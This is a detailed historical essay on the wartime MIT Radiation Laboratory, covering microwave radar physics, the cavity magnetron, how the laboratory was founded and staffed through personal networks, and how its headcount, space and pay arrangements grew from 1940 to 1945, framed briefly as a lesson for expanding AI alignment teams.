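# The Rapid Growth of the MIT Radiation Laboratory, 1940–1945

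## Why the laboratory was founded and what it was asked to build

The Radiation Laboratory was a wartime research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that developed radar for the United States and its allies. It specialized in microwave radar, which used radio waves a few centimetres long. It opened in November 1940, thirteen months before the United States entered the Second World War, and closed on the last day of 1945. According to the American Institute of Physics, it grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people over those five years. Nearly half of the money the United States spent on radar during the war went to equipment built to the laboratory's designs.

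Very few research organizations grow a hundredfold in five years and still deliver things that work, so the laboratory is worth studying for anyone who has to enlarge a technical team quickly. Today that includes companies expanding their AI alignment teams, which try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. The laboratory's story starts with a physics problem and the device that solved it.

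### How pulse radar works

A pulse radar sends out a very short burst of radio energy, then stops transmitting while its receiver picks up any echo. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). The pulse has to travel out and back, so every microsecond of delay means 150 metres of range. The range is R = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo that returns after 20 microseconds has come from an object 3 kilometres away. *Radar*, a booklet by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy that the US government issued in 1945, describes pulses as short as one microsecond, with a few thousandths of a second between them. By then engineers could time an echo to about a thirtieth of a microsecond, or some 5 metres of range.

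Timing alone gives no direction. That comes from the antenna, which sends the pulse out in a beam, like a searchlight's. The operator swings the antenna round, and the echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target. The narrower the beam, the better it fixes the direction. For a dish antenna the width of the beam is roughly

θ ≈ 70 × λ / D

where θ is the width in degrees, λ the wavelength and D the diameter of the dish, in the same units as λ. A dish 0.75 metres across, about what fits in the nose of a night fighter, gives a beam of about 9 degrees at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. At 1.5 metres, a common radar wavelength in 1940, the formula gives 140 degrees, which is no useful beam at all. A 9-degree beam at that wavelength would take a dish 11 metres across. The rule of thumb holds up against real hardware: the SCR-720, the night-fighter radar that eventually came out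 of the laboratory's first project, had a 74-centimetre dish and a beam of about 10 degrees.

On land or on a battleship, engineers could narrow the beam by building a large antenna, but an aeroplane had no room for one. Britain's best night fighters of 1940 carried a 1.5-metre set called AI (aircraft interception) Mark IV, whose pulses spread in nearly all directions, including straight down. Strong echoes from the ground drowned out every aircraft farther away than the fighter's own height, so a fighter at 2,000 metres could detect nothing beyond 2,000 metres. The 1946 summary report on radar by the National Defense Research Committee, the American agency that paid for the laboratory, noted that a fighter therefore had to fly high to search far, and that a bomber could come in underneath. German crews could have exploited this gap at any time but never fully did.

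A narrow beam would mostly miss the ground. It would also put more of the transmitter's energy on the target, separate two aircraft flying close together, and be harder for an enemy to jam.

### The missing transmitter

Radar engineers in several countries knew all this before the war, but they could not generate enough microwave power. The US Army's Signal Corps tried microwaves in the early 1930s but detected ships at only about 900 metres and vehicles at only about 75 metres. By 1936 it had turned to longer waves.

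An echo weakens with the fourth power of the range, because the pulse spreads out on the way to the target and the echo spreads out again on the way back. Doubling the range therefore takes sixteen times the transmitter power. The National Defense Research Committee described four transmitting tubes that existed or were in development by the summer of 1940. The last column below gives the result of the beam formula for each tube.

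| Tube | Wavelength | Power | Beam from a 0.75-metre dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klystron (Stanford University) | 12 cm | about 1 watt | 11° |
| Split-anode magnetron (RCA) | 8 cm | 20 watts | 7° |
| Resnatron (University of California) | 45 cm | about 1 kilowatt, peak | 42° |
| Cavity magnetron (University of Birmingham) | 10 cm | 10 kilowatts, peak | 9° |

Only the cavity magnetron combined a good beam with high power. The klystron and the older magnetron gave a good beam but almost no power, while the resnatron was powerful but lacked a good beam. John Randall and Harry Boot built the first cavity magnetron in February 1940 at Birmingham, in England, where they worked under the physicist Mark Oliphant. In their tube, a magnet bends electrons into circling paths inside a metal block. The electrons sweep past the mouths of cavities cut into the block and make them resonate, much as a bottle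 does when someone blows across its neck. The size of the cavities sets the wavelength. By June, the Birmingham group and British industry had a version that a factory could make.

The extra power increased radar's range roughly tenfold. British scientists estimated that a magnetron set in a night fighter could detect a bomber at 3 or 4 miles. Range varies with the fourth root of power, so with the same antenna and receiver but one watt instead of 10 kilowatts, it would fall to about a third of a mile. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, a ground controller at the time could steer a fighter by radio to a point 1 to 3 miles behind a bomber. The fighter's radar had to guide it from there, and a one-watt set would not have detected the bomber for most of that distance.

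### From a Washington committee to MIT

American scientists had begun organizing for war before they knew the magnetron existed. In June 1940, as France was falling, Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian agency for weapons research. Bush chaired the committee, which contracted with universities and companies rather than running its own laboratories. A year later it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also headed.

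One of the NDRC's members was Karl Compton, the president of MIT. He took charge of detection and picked Alfred Loomis to run the work. Alfred Loomis was a wealthy New York lawyer who had taken up physics and kept a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, outside the city, where he was already experimenting with microwaves. (He was no relation to F. Wheeler Loomis, the physicist who became the Radiation Laboratory's associate director in January 1941. Both men appear often in its history, usually on different sides of the contract: Alfred supervised the laboratory from outside, and Wheeler helped to run it from within.)

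Alfred Loomis's section of the NDRC soon became known as the Microwave Committee. Its stated aim was "the most effective military application of microwaves in the minimum time". When it first met, on 14 July 1940, its members were Loomis, Edward Bowles of MIT, Ralph Bown of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Hugh Willis of the Sperry Gyroscope Company. Men from RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse joined later, as did the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence. In late 1942 the committee became the NDRC's Division 14, with much the same people.

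Choosing microwaves in the summer of 1940 was a gamble. The choice avoided duplicating the Army and Navy's work on longer waves, and it suited civilians who were supposed to take on high-risk projects. But after two months of visiting laboratories, the members had found no tube, in production or in development, that promised enough power at 10 centimetres.

In September 1940 a British delegation, now known as the Tizard Mission, came to Washington to trade military secrets for American help. It was led by Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had chaired Britain's air-defence research committee. Its two radar specialists, John Cockcroft and Edward Bowen, stayed with Alfred Loomis at Tuxedo Park over the weekend of 28 September and showed committee members the magnetron they had brought by ship. Bell engineers watched it run on 6 October and began to copy it the next day.

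The committee now wanted to follow the British and set up a central laboratory staffed mainly by university physicists. Compton described the search for a site in an introductory note to Henney's *Index* (1953), the last of 28 volumes in which the laboratory's staff wrote up their work. The site had to be near an airfield, for trials with aircraft, and near the sea, for trials with ships. The committee looked first at a Carnegie Institution laboratory in Washington, but another NDRC project had moved in and needed the space. It then planned to use a hangar at Bolling Field, an Army airfield in the same city.

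Frank Jewett of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who also sat on the NDRC, made a rival offer of Bell's own buildings in Manhattan and pointed to the company's experience of managing similar research in the First World War. The offer was serious on engineering grounds, since Bell was about to make the magnetrons, but Bush, Alfred Loomis and Bowles insisted on placing the laboratory at a university.

Compton wrote that when he reached Washington for the meeting that was to approve the Bolling Field plan, Bush and Alfred Loomis told him the Army now had other plans for the field. They asked him whether MIT could supply 11,000 square feet of floor space and the use of a National Guard hangar at the East Boston airport, beside the harbour. He telephoned his vice-president, James Killian, who called back within a few hours, on 17 October, to say yes. The Microwave Committee approved the MIT plan the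 next day, and the NDRC approved it a week later.

The National Defense Research Committee gave a different reason in its own report. It mentioned delays at Bolling Field but put more weight on its lack of legal power to run a laboratory, which meant it had to work through an existing institution. That can hardly be the whole explanation. According to Compton's note in Henney, the planners had already drafted a contract for the Carnegie Institution to run the Bolling Field laboratory, and such a contract would have met the legal requirement. Compton's version fits the sequence of events better, although he was writing thirteen years later and wrongly credited the magnetron to Oliphant alone in the same note.

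Compton also left out his own doubts. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the period, he feared the effect on the campus, and the committee's members had to persuade him. He kept out of the formal decision, and he had reason to be careful, since the choice had been made among friends. Bowles was an MIT professor, and Alfred Loomis was a trustee of both MIT and the Carnegie Institution who had personally paid for microwave research at MIT. MIT did have a real claim, because Bowles's department had spent about two years on a microwave system for landing aircraft blind. Still, nobody seems to have chosen MIT because it could hold thousands of people. Compton called the failure of the two Washington plans "a blessing in disguise", because neither site would have had room for the growth that followed.

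The founders chose the name Radiation Laboratory after Lawrence's cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley. They wanted outsiders to think their physicists were doing nuclear physics, which in 1940 seemed a harmless academic pursuit.

### Three projects, and the difference between a component and a system

The Microwave Committee gave the new laboratory three jobs, chosen largely to meet British needs.

Project I, the most urgent, was a 10-centimetre radar for night fighters, to replace sets like the AI Mark IV. German bombers were attacking British cities by night. Bowen, who stayed in America to help, drew on his experience with the Royal Air Force to write the specifications.

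Project II was to build a radar accurate enough to aim anti-aircraft guns. A 9-degree beam is much too coarse for that, so Alfred Loomis proposed conical scanning, in which the antenna rapidly swings its beam around in a small cone. If the target is on the axis of the cone, the echo stays steady. If the target is off to one side, the echo rises and falls once per turn, and the timing of the rise shows which way to correct. The resulting set, the SCR-584, could follow an aircraft to within about a tenth of a degree.

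For Project III, the committee wanted a navigation aid that would let an aircraft crew 500 miles from base find their position to within a quarter of a mile, without transmitting anything an enemy could pick up. Alfred Loomis outlined the scheme, later called Loran, which used neither microwaves nor the magnetron. Pairs of ground stations send synchronized pulses, and the navigator measures how much later one pulse arrives than the other. Each time difference places the aircraft somewhere on a known curve, and two curves cross at its position.

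Lee DuBridge, the physicist whom the committee recruited as director, wrote in Henney that the laboratory's first project, the night-fighter radar, mattered less in the war than the many other sets that grew out of it. Those sets were used for finding submarines, bombing through cloud and navigating ships. The laboratory could branch out in this way partly because most of a radar's parts do not depend on what the radar is for.

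Engineers at the laboratory called those parts components. The main ones in the first set were the pulser, which delivers short pulses of high voltage; the magnetron, which turns each pulse into microwaves; the antenna; the receiver, which amplifies the faint echo; and the indicator, the screen on which the operator reads it. A system is the complete radar, put together for one use. A set for a particular aircraft, for example, has to suit that airframe, its crew and their task. An improved receiver can go into a dozen different systems.

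The committee's first orders followed this division. Bowen drew a block diagram of the night-fighter set. On the day the NDRC approved the contract with MIT, it also approved five contracts with industrial firms to develop and supply the set's components. The laboratory's physicists had to make the components work together, and they soon ran into a problem in combining them. A fighter has room for only one antenna, so the same dish must both send and receive, but the outgoing pulse was strong enough to burn out the crystal detector in the receiver. The first set they ran, on an MIT roof in January 1941, avoided this by using two dishes. Within a week they had partly solved the problem by putting a klystron in front of the crystal as a buffer, and the set ran with one dish.

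The NDRC set aside $455,000 for the first year of all this work, enough for a laboratory of about fifty people, including mechanics and secretaries. Some of those involved expected to finish the basic research in nine to twelve months and then disband.

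## Recruiting the first staff from nuclear physics

In mid-October 1940 the Microwave Committee was about to have money for some fifty people, but it had hired nobody. It could not advertise the jobs because even the word "radar" was secret. It could have recruited radio engineers, who at least knew how to build transmitters and receivers, and Jewett's offer of Bell's buildings in Manhattan favored that approach.

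The Laboratory recruited through a professional network. Each offer came from someone who already knew the candidate's work, and those who accepted then asked people they knew. This method is quick because nobody has to assess a stranger. It also suits secret work, because a candidate who knows nothing about the job may still trust the person offering it. However, people unknown to anyone in the network never hear about the job.

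In Henney, DuBridge gave the committee's reasons for preferring physicists. British radar laboratories had done well with them. Electrical and radio engineers were already moving into industrial laboratories to work on war orders, while most physicists were still available. Few engineers had any training in microwaves, and physicists seemed likely to learn a field that rested directly on basic physics.

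Forty-five years later, in the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Lee DuBridge* (1986), DuBridge was blunter and called the choice "really a personal thing". He had hired his good friends in physics, just as Frederick Terman, the Stanford engineer who set up a separate laboratory to work on jamming enemy radar, had hired his good friends in electrical engineering. Both accounts can be true, since the committee had arguments for recruiting physicists in general, and friendship largely determined which ones were hired.

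### A telephone call, a conference and a lunch

The committee's recruiter was Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron. This machine uses a magnet to keep charged particles circling and a high-frequency voltage to speed them up each time they cross a gap. Through the 1930s, physicists who wanted their own cyclotron turned to his laboratory at Berkeley for advice. Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, credits Lawrence's success as a recruiter to these contacts. Lawrence was also close to Alfred Loomis, who had put some of his fortune into Lawrence's projects.

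Lawrence declined to direct the new laboratory. On 15 October he telephoned DuBridge from Alfred Loomis's apartment in New York. DuBridge was 39 and headed the physics department at the University of Rochester. Lawrence could not tell him what the job was, only that it was very important. DuBridge took the train that evening and accepted the next day, when he met Lawrence and Loomis at the Hotel Commodore. MIT agreed to house the laboratory the day after that.

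DuBridge told the American Institute of Physics that he served simply because he was asked. He had written to Bush earlier to offer his department's help, as other heads of physics departments had, but he doubted that the letter made any difference. His older tie to Lawrence probably counted for more. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, DuBridge had supervised the building of a cyclotron at Rochester at Lawrence's urging, and its proton beam had the highest energy in the world at the time. He had also reviewed papers for several physics journals, including the *Physical Review*. American physics was then a small profession, so this gave him a fair idea of who was good.

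The two men began asking colleagues at once. They visited Louis Turner at Princeton, and DuBridge used a seminar at Indiana University to sound out Wheeler Loomis, who headed physics at the University of Illinois, and Isidor Rabi of Columbia University.

At the end of October, a conference on applied nuclear physics brought about 600 physicists to MIT. It had not been called to staff a radar laboratory. The Mineralogical Society of America carried the printed notice, which invited anyone who could take part or benefit and asked for letters by 1 October, only days after committee members first saw the magnetron. But Alfred Loomis and Bowles made use of the conference, adding laboratory visits and seminars on microwaves. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, those attending noticed the sudden interest in microwaves and the number of private meetings.

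On 30 October Alfred Loomis and Compton gave a lunch at the Algonquin Club in Boston for about two dozen of the visitors. The guests signed secrecy agreements before hearing what the laboratory was for. The recruiting reached roughly one in twenty-five of the people at the conference, which was open to anyone.

Rabi joined within weeks and brought Jerrold Zacharias and Norman Ramsey, who had worked with him at Columbia. Lawrence sent Luis Alvarez and Edwin McMillan from his own laboratory. About fifteen physicists met at MIT on 10 November and agreed to organize the laboratory initially into small sections, one for each main component. By mid-December the laboratory had about thirty physicists, three guards, two stockroom men and one secretary.

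DuBridge wrote in Henney that most of the men who would lead the laboratory through all five years had arrived by 1 January 1941. If he was right, an organization that eventually employed almost 4,000 people recruited most of its leaders in eleven weeks, through telephone calls, visits and lunches. Any biases in that network of contacts would therefore have affected who led the laboratory.

### What recruits knew when they accepted

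Some of the best evidence on how recruitment worked comes from interviews that recruits gave decades later. They remembered the laboratory fondly, and nobody seems to have collected the memories of those who refused. The recruits agree that they knew little before accepting.

McMillan had the most to give up. Earlier in 1940 he and Philip Abelson had discovered neptunium, the first element beyond uranium, and by autumn he was working alone to identify the element it decays into, now called plutonium. In the American Institute of Physics' *Edwin McMillan* (1972), he recalled that Lawrence asked him and Alvarez to go to MIT for what was supposed to be a few months. He went, though he never believed it would be that short, because he thought people who get into war work do not drop it that easily.

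Lawrence's recruits soon began recruiting others. Ray Herb, who built electrostatic accelerators at the University of Wisconsin, was one of Lawrence's early choices, and he asked his colleague Ragnar Rollefson to join. Herb seems to have told him only that the work involved "detecting problems", as Rollefson recalled in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Ragnar Rollefson* (1991). Rollefson was persuaded because the work mattered to the armed forces and many very good physicists were already there. The work was also exciting and looked hard.

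Robert Bacher of Cornell University joined the laboratory about a year before his junior colleague Gerald Tape. At Christmas 1941, according to the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* (1991), Bacher advised Tape to follow him. Tape objected that he knew nothing about what went on there. Bacher said that was all right and that Tape would like it. Tape was at MIT by the beginning of February and learned what the laboratory did on his first day.

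Not every recruit agreed at once. In the spring of 1942, Wheeler Loomis returned to his old department to recruit staff, and Russell O'Neal, a young instructor, asked him whether the work had anything to do with nuclear physics. Loomis said no, and O'Neal said he was not interested. Loomis replied that there were other things in life, and that this work could profoundly influence the outcome of the war. O'Neal slept badly and, still without having heard the word "radar", accepted the next morning, as he recounted in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal*.

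By then the United States was at war. Tape named Pearl Harbor as one of his motives, and the war was also central to O'Neal's answer. The recruits of 1940 did not have this motive, which makes their readiness to come on a friend's word more striking. The laboratory could not have recruited them by advertisement, because it had no description of the work to give.

### What cyclotron builders knew, and what they lacked

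Compton thought there was a technical reason for choosing cyclotron builders. He wrote in Henney that cyclotrons, like radar, involve pulsing large amounts of high-frequency electric power. DuBridge, who had built a cyclotron, disagreed. He told the American Institute of Physics that cyclotron oscillators were "very different" from radar in technology and purpose, and that the two had only Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, in common.

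The numbers are on DuBridge's side. A particle in a cyclotron circles at the frequency

f = qB / 2πm

where q is its charge, m its mass and B the strength of the magnetic field, and the oscillator has to keep time with it. For a proton in a field of 1.5 tesla, a reasonable figure for a large magnet of the period, f comes to about 23 million cycles per second, which corresponds to a radio wavelength of 13 metres. A 10-centimetre magnetron runs at 3,000 million cycles per second, 130 times faster. At the lower frequency a short piece of wire behaves like a piece of wire. At the higher one, 2.5 centimetres of it is a quarter of a wavelength and can act as an antenna, so a builder has to carry the power inside closed lines or hollow metal pipes and design every joint afresh.

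Compton's argument still has some merit as a claim about habits of work. Cyclotron builders handled high voltages and large oscillators, and they made most of their own equipment. DuBridge's team at Rochester borrowed the metal for its magnet, got electrical equipment from firms for free, and raised $4,000 locally for the rest. McMillan spent part of 1940 planning the power supply for the oscillator of Lawrence's next cyclotron and visiting manufacturers who might build it. Milton White's old job was probably the closest to his new one. He had run one of Lawrence's small cyclotrons, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Milton White* (1972), and at MIT he led the group working on pulsers. Guyford Stever, who started in that group, mentions White's role in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:H. Guyford Stever*.

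The nuclear physicists were also used to working in teams. Most physicists of the 1930s worked alone or in pairs, but a large cyclotron required a crew, and Seidel describes Lawrence's crew as accustomed to long days working together on one machine. According to Berkeley Lab's *75 Years of World-Class Science*, such "cyclotroneers" were considered "ideal for crash programs" in 1940.

The recruits knew nothing about radar, and most of them knew little about radio engineering. DuBridge said that his training in physics had been no help at all for the job, and that nothing a graduate school taught could have prepared him for radar or for running something so large. He was modest and may have exaggerated, but he was in a good position to know, and his answer makes it hard to credit the laboratory's success to what its recruits had studied.

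Rollefson's case supports the same conclusion. He had spent the 1930s measuring how molecules absorb and bend infrared light, not building accelerators. His first job, in 1942, was to mount a transmitter on the back of a radar dish, so that high-power microwaves no longer had to pass through a rotating joint, where they tended to spark. Colleagues warned him that the returning signal would cut in and out because the sliding contacts in the joint were unreliable. He put three or four contacts side by side, and the joint never gave trouble. If a single contact fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, three of them fail together one time in a million.

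Rollefson then ran magnetrons rated at 50 kilowatts at several hundred kilowatts to see what would break, and got such good range that a visitor came from England to ask how he did it. Rollefson himself said the set was not fit for military use because it ran too close to breakdown. Making a set dependable took a different skill from finding out quickly what was possible, which a physicist could do.

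### On the roof and in the air

The new staff gave themselves until 6 January 1941 to build a working radar. They switched on a set on the roof of MIT's Building 6 on 4 January, eight weeks after the first meeting, and within minutes it picked up echoes from the Boston skyline across the Charles River. A large concrete water tank north of the city gave such a strong echo that they used it to calibrate the equipment.

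The result was impressive for people who had mostly never seen a radar, but it is only weak evidence that hiring physicists was the right decision. The physicists made the system work together, using a magnetron and other main components that came from industry and a plan from Bowen, who had years of experience with airborne radar.

They then had to work out on their own how to make the set work with a single dish. This required a transmit-receive switch, which disconnects the receiver while the pulse goes out and reconnects it in time for the echo. No mechanical switch is fast enough. The switches that became standard used a spark, and McMillan explained the principle to the American Institute of Physics. The outgoing pulse makes a spark jump across a small gap, which takes the voltage off the delicate detector. When the pulse ends, the spark stops and the much weaker echo gets through.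 The spark must not absorb too much of the power meant for the antenna, and it must stop quickly, because a switch that takes ten microseconds to recover keeps the radar from detecting anything within 1.5 kilometres.

McMillan tried to invent a switch in which a stream of electrons would alter the response of a metal cavity, but it didn't work. James Lawson, one of the few on the staff with a strong background in amateur radio, succeeded. His first version, the klystron buffer, was working by 10 January, and DuBridge telegraphed Washington, "have succeeded with one eye". One case doesn't support a broad conclusion, but the experience that most helped Lawson overcome this first serious obstacle came from a hobby.

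On 10 March the equipment flew for the first time, in a B-18, an old Army bomber fitted with a Plexiglas nose that microwaves could pass through. McMillan soon took charge of these trials. Over the following weeks the radar detected aircraft and ships, and on a flight past the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, it detected surfaced submarines. That flight is usually dated to 27 March, with the submarines three miles away. McMillan, using his own records, dated the first such detection to 29 April, and remembered that Sir Hugh Dowding, who had led Britain's fighter defence in 1940, was on board. There may have been two flights, the second partly a demonstration for Dowding. On either date, the laboratory had found within six months of opening that its night-fighter radar could be used to hunt submarines, which was not one of the three jobs the committee had given the laboratory.

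The flights also exposed what the staff did not know. They had wired the equipment as they would a bench experiment, and wires broke and parts came loose in the air. After long preparations, crews would fly out over the ocean and have to turn back. The set needed more electricity than the aircraft could supply, so it drew on two small petrol generators in the bomb bay. McMillan thought the team lost as much time to those generators as to anything else. Before one flight, he dropped a finished pulser from a couple of inches above the table to see if it would still work. Its builders were furious, but it worked, and he liked to call this the laboratory's first environmental test.

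McMillan had little patience with such breakdowns. He said that one learns something when a radar lacks the power to detect a target, but not when a wire breaks, because people already knew how to make wiring that would survive in an aircraft. Those people were engineers, and the laboratory had hardly any. It compensated in part by handing its work over to others. In May 1941, six months after the first meeting, it gave a model of the night-fighter set to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had an Army order to develop and produce it.

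### Who paid for the method

The committee recruited through its contacts in university physics departments, but most of the Americans who already knew about radar worked in Army and Navy laboratories. Rollefson told the IEEE History Center that when he visited the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington later in the war, he found that its staff had for several years been using something that people at MIT were praising as a wonderful invention. He went back and told them so. He could no longer say what the invention was, and he thought the reverse had probably happened too. Recruiting a few people from the Navy's laboratory in 1940 might have prevented some of this duplication.

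The laboratory also recruited some engineers. Louis Moose, who had a degree in electrical engineering from Berkeley, came in May 1941 because his professor there recruited him. The summary of the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose* mentions a slight bias towards physicists. Rollefson noticed no friction between the two professions. Both men were insiders, though, and bias in this kind of recruiting mainly affects people who are never asked to join. No count of them exists. DuBridge did not believe that only physicists could have done such work, and pointed to what chemists achieved in their own wartime laboratories.

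The losses were more visible in university departments. When Herb first asked for Rollefson, before the United States entered the war, the president of the University of Wisconsin refused to let him go and said that MIT already had too many physicists. Herb asked again after Pearl Harbor, and Rollefson left without consulting the president. At Cornell, Bacher had led a small cyclotron group. He left for MIT and Tape followed him, while three or four others went to Purdue University and then to the atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Tape told the IEEE History Center that only one member of the group ever returned to Cornell. At Berkeley, Glenn Seaborg wrote to McMillan for permission to take over the search for the next element. The two corresponded for about a month, partly because someone had to look for the notes McMillan had left behind.

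Most of these people were on one-year leaves of absence that MIT had negotiated with their universities, since nobody knew in 1940 how long the work would last. By March or April 1941 the universities wanted to know whether their professors would be back in the autumn, but Congress did not vote the next year's money until the end of June. According to Compton's note in Henney, MIT's executive committee guaranteed half a million dollars of salaries out of its own resources. That covered about half of what the laboratory needed, so Compton went to John D. Rockefeller Jr., who guaranteed another half million. Compton believed that the staff would have broken up without these guarantees.

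Recruits who had come because a friend asked could also leave for the same reason. In the summer of 1941 Lawrence decided that a new Navy-sponsored laboratory in San Diego, which worked on detecting submarines by sound, needed McMillan more than MIT did. McMillan, who had been at the Radiation Laboratory for nine months and was running its field tests, left on 5 August.

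## How far and how fast the staff grew, and how people were hired and kept

McMillan left the Radiation Laboratory early, and about 2,300 people had left by the time the war ended. The staff still grew, peaking at 3,897 employees in August 1945, the month Japan surrendered. That was roughly a hundred times its size in December 1940, but the number of scientists grew far less.

### What grew a hundredfold

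In mid-December 1940 the laboratory had 36 people, about thirty of them physicists and the rest guards, stockroom men and a secretary. In August 1945 it had 108 times as many people on its payroll.

The laboratory sorted its employees into "staff", meaning scientists and engineers, and "non-staff", meaning technicians, shop workers, clerks and everyone else. At its peak it had 1,189 staff, 1,301 non-staff men and 1,407 non-staff women. The staff was then about 40 times the size of the original group of thirty physicists.

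The American Institute of Physics described growth from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people, a factor of 130, but this compares scientists at the start with all staff at the end. MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts the 1945 peak at 3,500, but DuBridge's figure in Henney, just under 4,000, agrees with the detailed count, which is probably more reliable.

In 1940 the laboratory had five physicists for every other employee, but by 1945 it had more than two non-staff employees for every scientist or engineer. Wires broke and parts came loose on the early test flights, which showed that a laboratory made up almost entirely of physicists lacked other skills it needed. Most of the people it added later were hired for work other than physics.

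### How fast it grew

The National Defense Research Committee gave headcounts for the end of each year in its 1946 report, which DuBridge helped to write. They make it possible to work out how long the laboratory took to double in size during each period. If the headcount goes from N₁ to N₂ in t months at a steady percentage rate, the doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

In 1942, for example, the headcount rose from 450 to 1,700, a factor of 3.8, so it doubled about every 6.3 months. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of employees who had arrived since the previous date. The actual share was higher because some earlier employees had left.

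| Date | Employees | Doubling time since previous date | Average net gain per month | Newcomers since previous date, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 1940 | 36 | | | |
| End of 1941 | about 450 | 3.4 months | 33 | 92% |
| End of 1942 | 1,700 | 6.3 months | 104 | 74% |
| End of 1943 | 2,700 | 18 months | 83 | 37% |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | about 37 months | 60 | 31% |

The committee's report also says the laboratory had nearly 500 people at the end of 1941. Using 500 instead of 450 changes the first two doubling times only slightly, to 3.3 and 6.8 months.

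DuBridge wrote in Henney that American entry into the war enormously accelerated recruiting. The average monthly gain in staff did triple, but percentage growth was already slowing. The laboratory had grown more than tenfold before the United States entered the war, and it never matched that percentage rate again.

The difficulty of absorbing newcomers depends on both how many there are and how large the existing staff is. In 1941 nearly everyone was new, but there were only a few hundred of them. The National Defense Research Committee recalled that the early laboratory had scarcely needed formal coordination because the group was small and got on well. In 1942, a staff of 450 had to absorb at least 1,250 more people, almost three each. The scientific staff also grew fastest that year.

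According to the same report, the laboratory had reached "full maturity" by the end of 1942, but this is hard to reconcile with its account of 1943. A large share of the people who arrived that year were non-technical or young and inexperienced. The administrative load on senior scientists became extremely heavy, and they handed more and more responsibility to younger colleagues. The report calls it fortunate that a considerable group of able young leaders emerged, which suggests that the laboratory had not planned on it.

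### Finding room for them

The laboratory started with about 10,000 square feet in MIT's Building 4, or about 280 square feet per person, and soon added a shack on the roof of Building 6. Early in 1941 its leaders saw that MIT's existing buildings would not be enough and began planning a permanent one, Building 24, which went up that autumn.

By early 1942 the laboratory had 111,000 square feet in five places: Building 24, the laboratory's two original sites, rooms borrowed from the mechanical engineers, and a former milk company's building two blocks from campus. People who needed to work together were now scattered, which made their work harder to coordinate.

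MIT added five floors to Building 24 almost as soon as the laboratory moved in. In April 1942 it began Building 22, a three-storey wooden building next door, connected to Building 24 by an overpass. The laboratory still needed more space and kept renting rooms around Cambridge until Compton protested and pressed for another large building. Builders put up Building 20 from mill lumber in 1943, and the laboratory moved in early the next year. The flight crews also outgrew their hangar, and in May 1944 they moved from East Boston to an Army air base at Bedford, which had longer runways.

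In August 1945 the laboratory had more than 400,000 square feet of laboratories and offices, a fortyfold increase. Space per employee had fallen from about 280 square feet to a little over 100. Space per scientist was about 335 square feet, almost the same as in 1940, although the scientists now shared the space with more than twice their number of technicians, clerks and shop workers. The match with 1940 may be a coincidence, and DuBridge's rounder total of half a million square feet would put the 1945 figure at 420.

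### Wheeler Loomis and the later hiring

According to DuBridge, about one recruit arrived each day in the first weeks. The laboratory employed 6,215 people in all, an average of about four new people every working day for nearly five years.

Wheeler Loomis was responsible for personnel from January 1941. He had spent the 1930s building up the physics department at the University of Illinois with little money, in a town far from any large city. In *Francis Wheeler Loomis*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Seitz (1991) wrote that Loomis and DuBridge earned the staff's respect by attending to personal and professional needs at every rank. Seitz was not a neutral source, because he was a friend of Loomis and owed his post at Illinois to him.

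It does fit what Loomis did later. After the war, when a junior physicist at Illinois had an attractive offer elsewhere, Loomis sometimes promised him a permanent post at a stated rank as soon as one came free. According to Seitz, he always kept the promise, and the department called it "Loomis tenure". At MIT he had no permanent posts to offer, since everyone expected the laboratory to close when the war ended.

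The laboratory still recruited scientists through personal contacts well after the first winter. Bacher approached Tape, for example, and Loomis went back to Illinois to recruit. About two-thirds of the physicists Loomis had hired there in the 1930s eventually left, many of them for war work.

By 1945 the staff came from 69 academic institutions, so recruiting had spread well beyond Berkeley, Columbia and the other departments that supplied the founders. The average was at most 17 people per institution, since some staff came from industry, and the large departments surely sent many more than the small ones. The recruits included astronomers, mathematicians, physiologists and even people trained in music and anthropology. Physicists still ran the laboratory, and Henry Guerlac, whom it employed to write its history, called it "a physicist's world".

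### Paying people from many places

A scientist on leave from a university received a salary tied to his university pay. This rule is sensible for a one-year loan because the scientist loses nothing by coming and the university can take him back without arguing about money.

Differences in pay became a problem when staff stayed on loan for years. Recruits from industry earned more than those from universities, and pay also varied between universities, so people with similar jobs could earn quite different amounts. By 1942 the differences were so large that administrators feared morale would collapse. A reorganization of the pay system that year let them give merit increases to selected people.

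The increases didn't remove the differences in pay, because they rewarded individuals instead of setting one rate for each job. Somebody also had to judge each person's work. Recruiting through friends had mostly avoided that problem because the recruiter already knew the candidate, but no director could know the work of all 1,700 employees.

Compton wrote in Henney that MIT, as the NDRC's first large contractor, became the "guinea pig" for setting salary and wage scales and many other contract terms. MIT also had to pay wages and other bills before the government reimbursed it. Vouchers took so long to clear that it was continuously out of pocket, eventually by several million dollars, and drew down its endowment fund in the meantime. A university with less money might have had to hire more slowly.

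### The draft dispute of 1944

Microwave radar was so new that many of the people who knew it best were in their twenties, and the armed forces wanted men of that age. The laboratory therefore depended on the draft authorities not to draft its young scientists.

In the spring of 1944 the head of the draft system in Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the laboratory. Compton protested to Robert Patterson, the Undersecretary of War. He wrote that morale had reached "an all-time low" and that the draft was taking up "nine tenths of the worries" of his most effective colleagues. Bush and OSRD intervened, and the laboratory kept the men.

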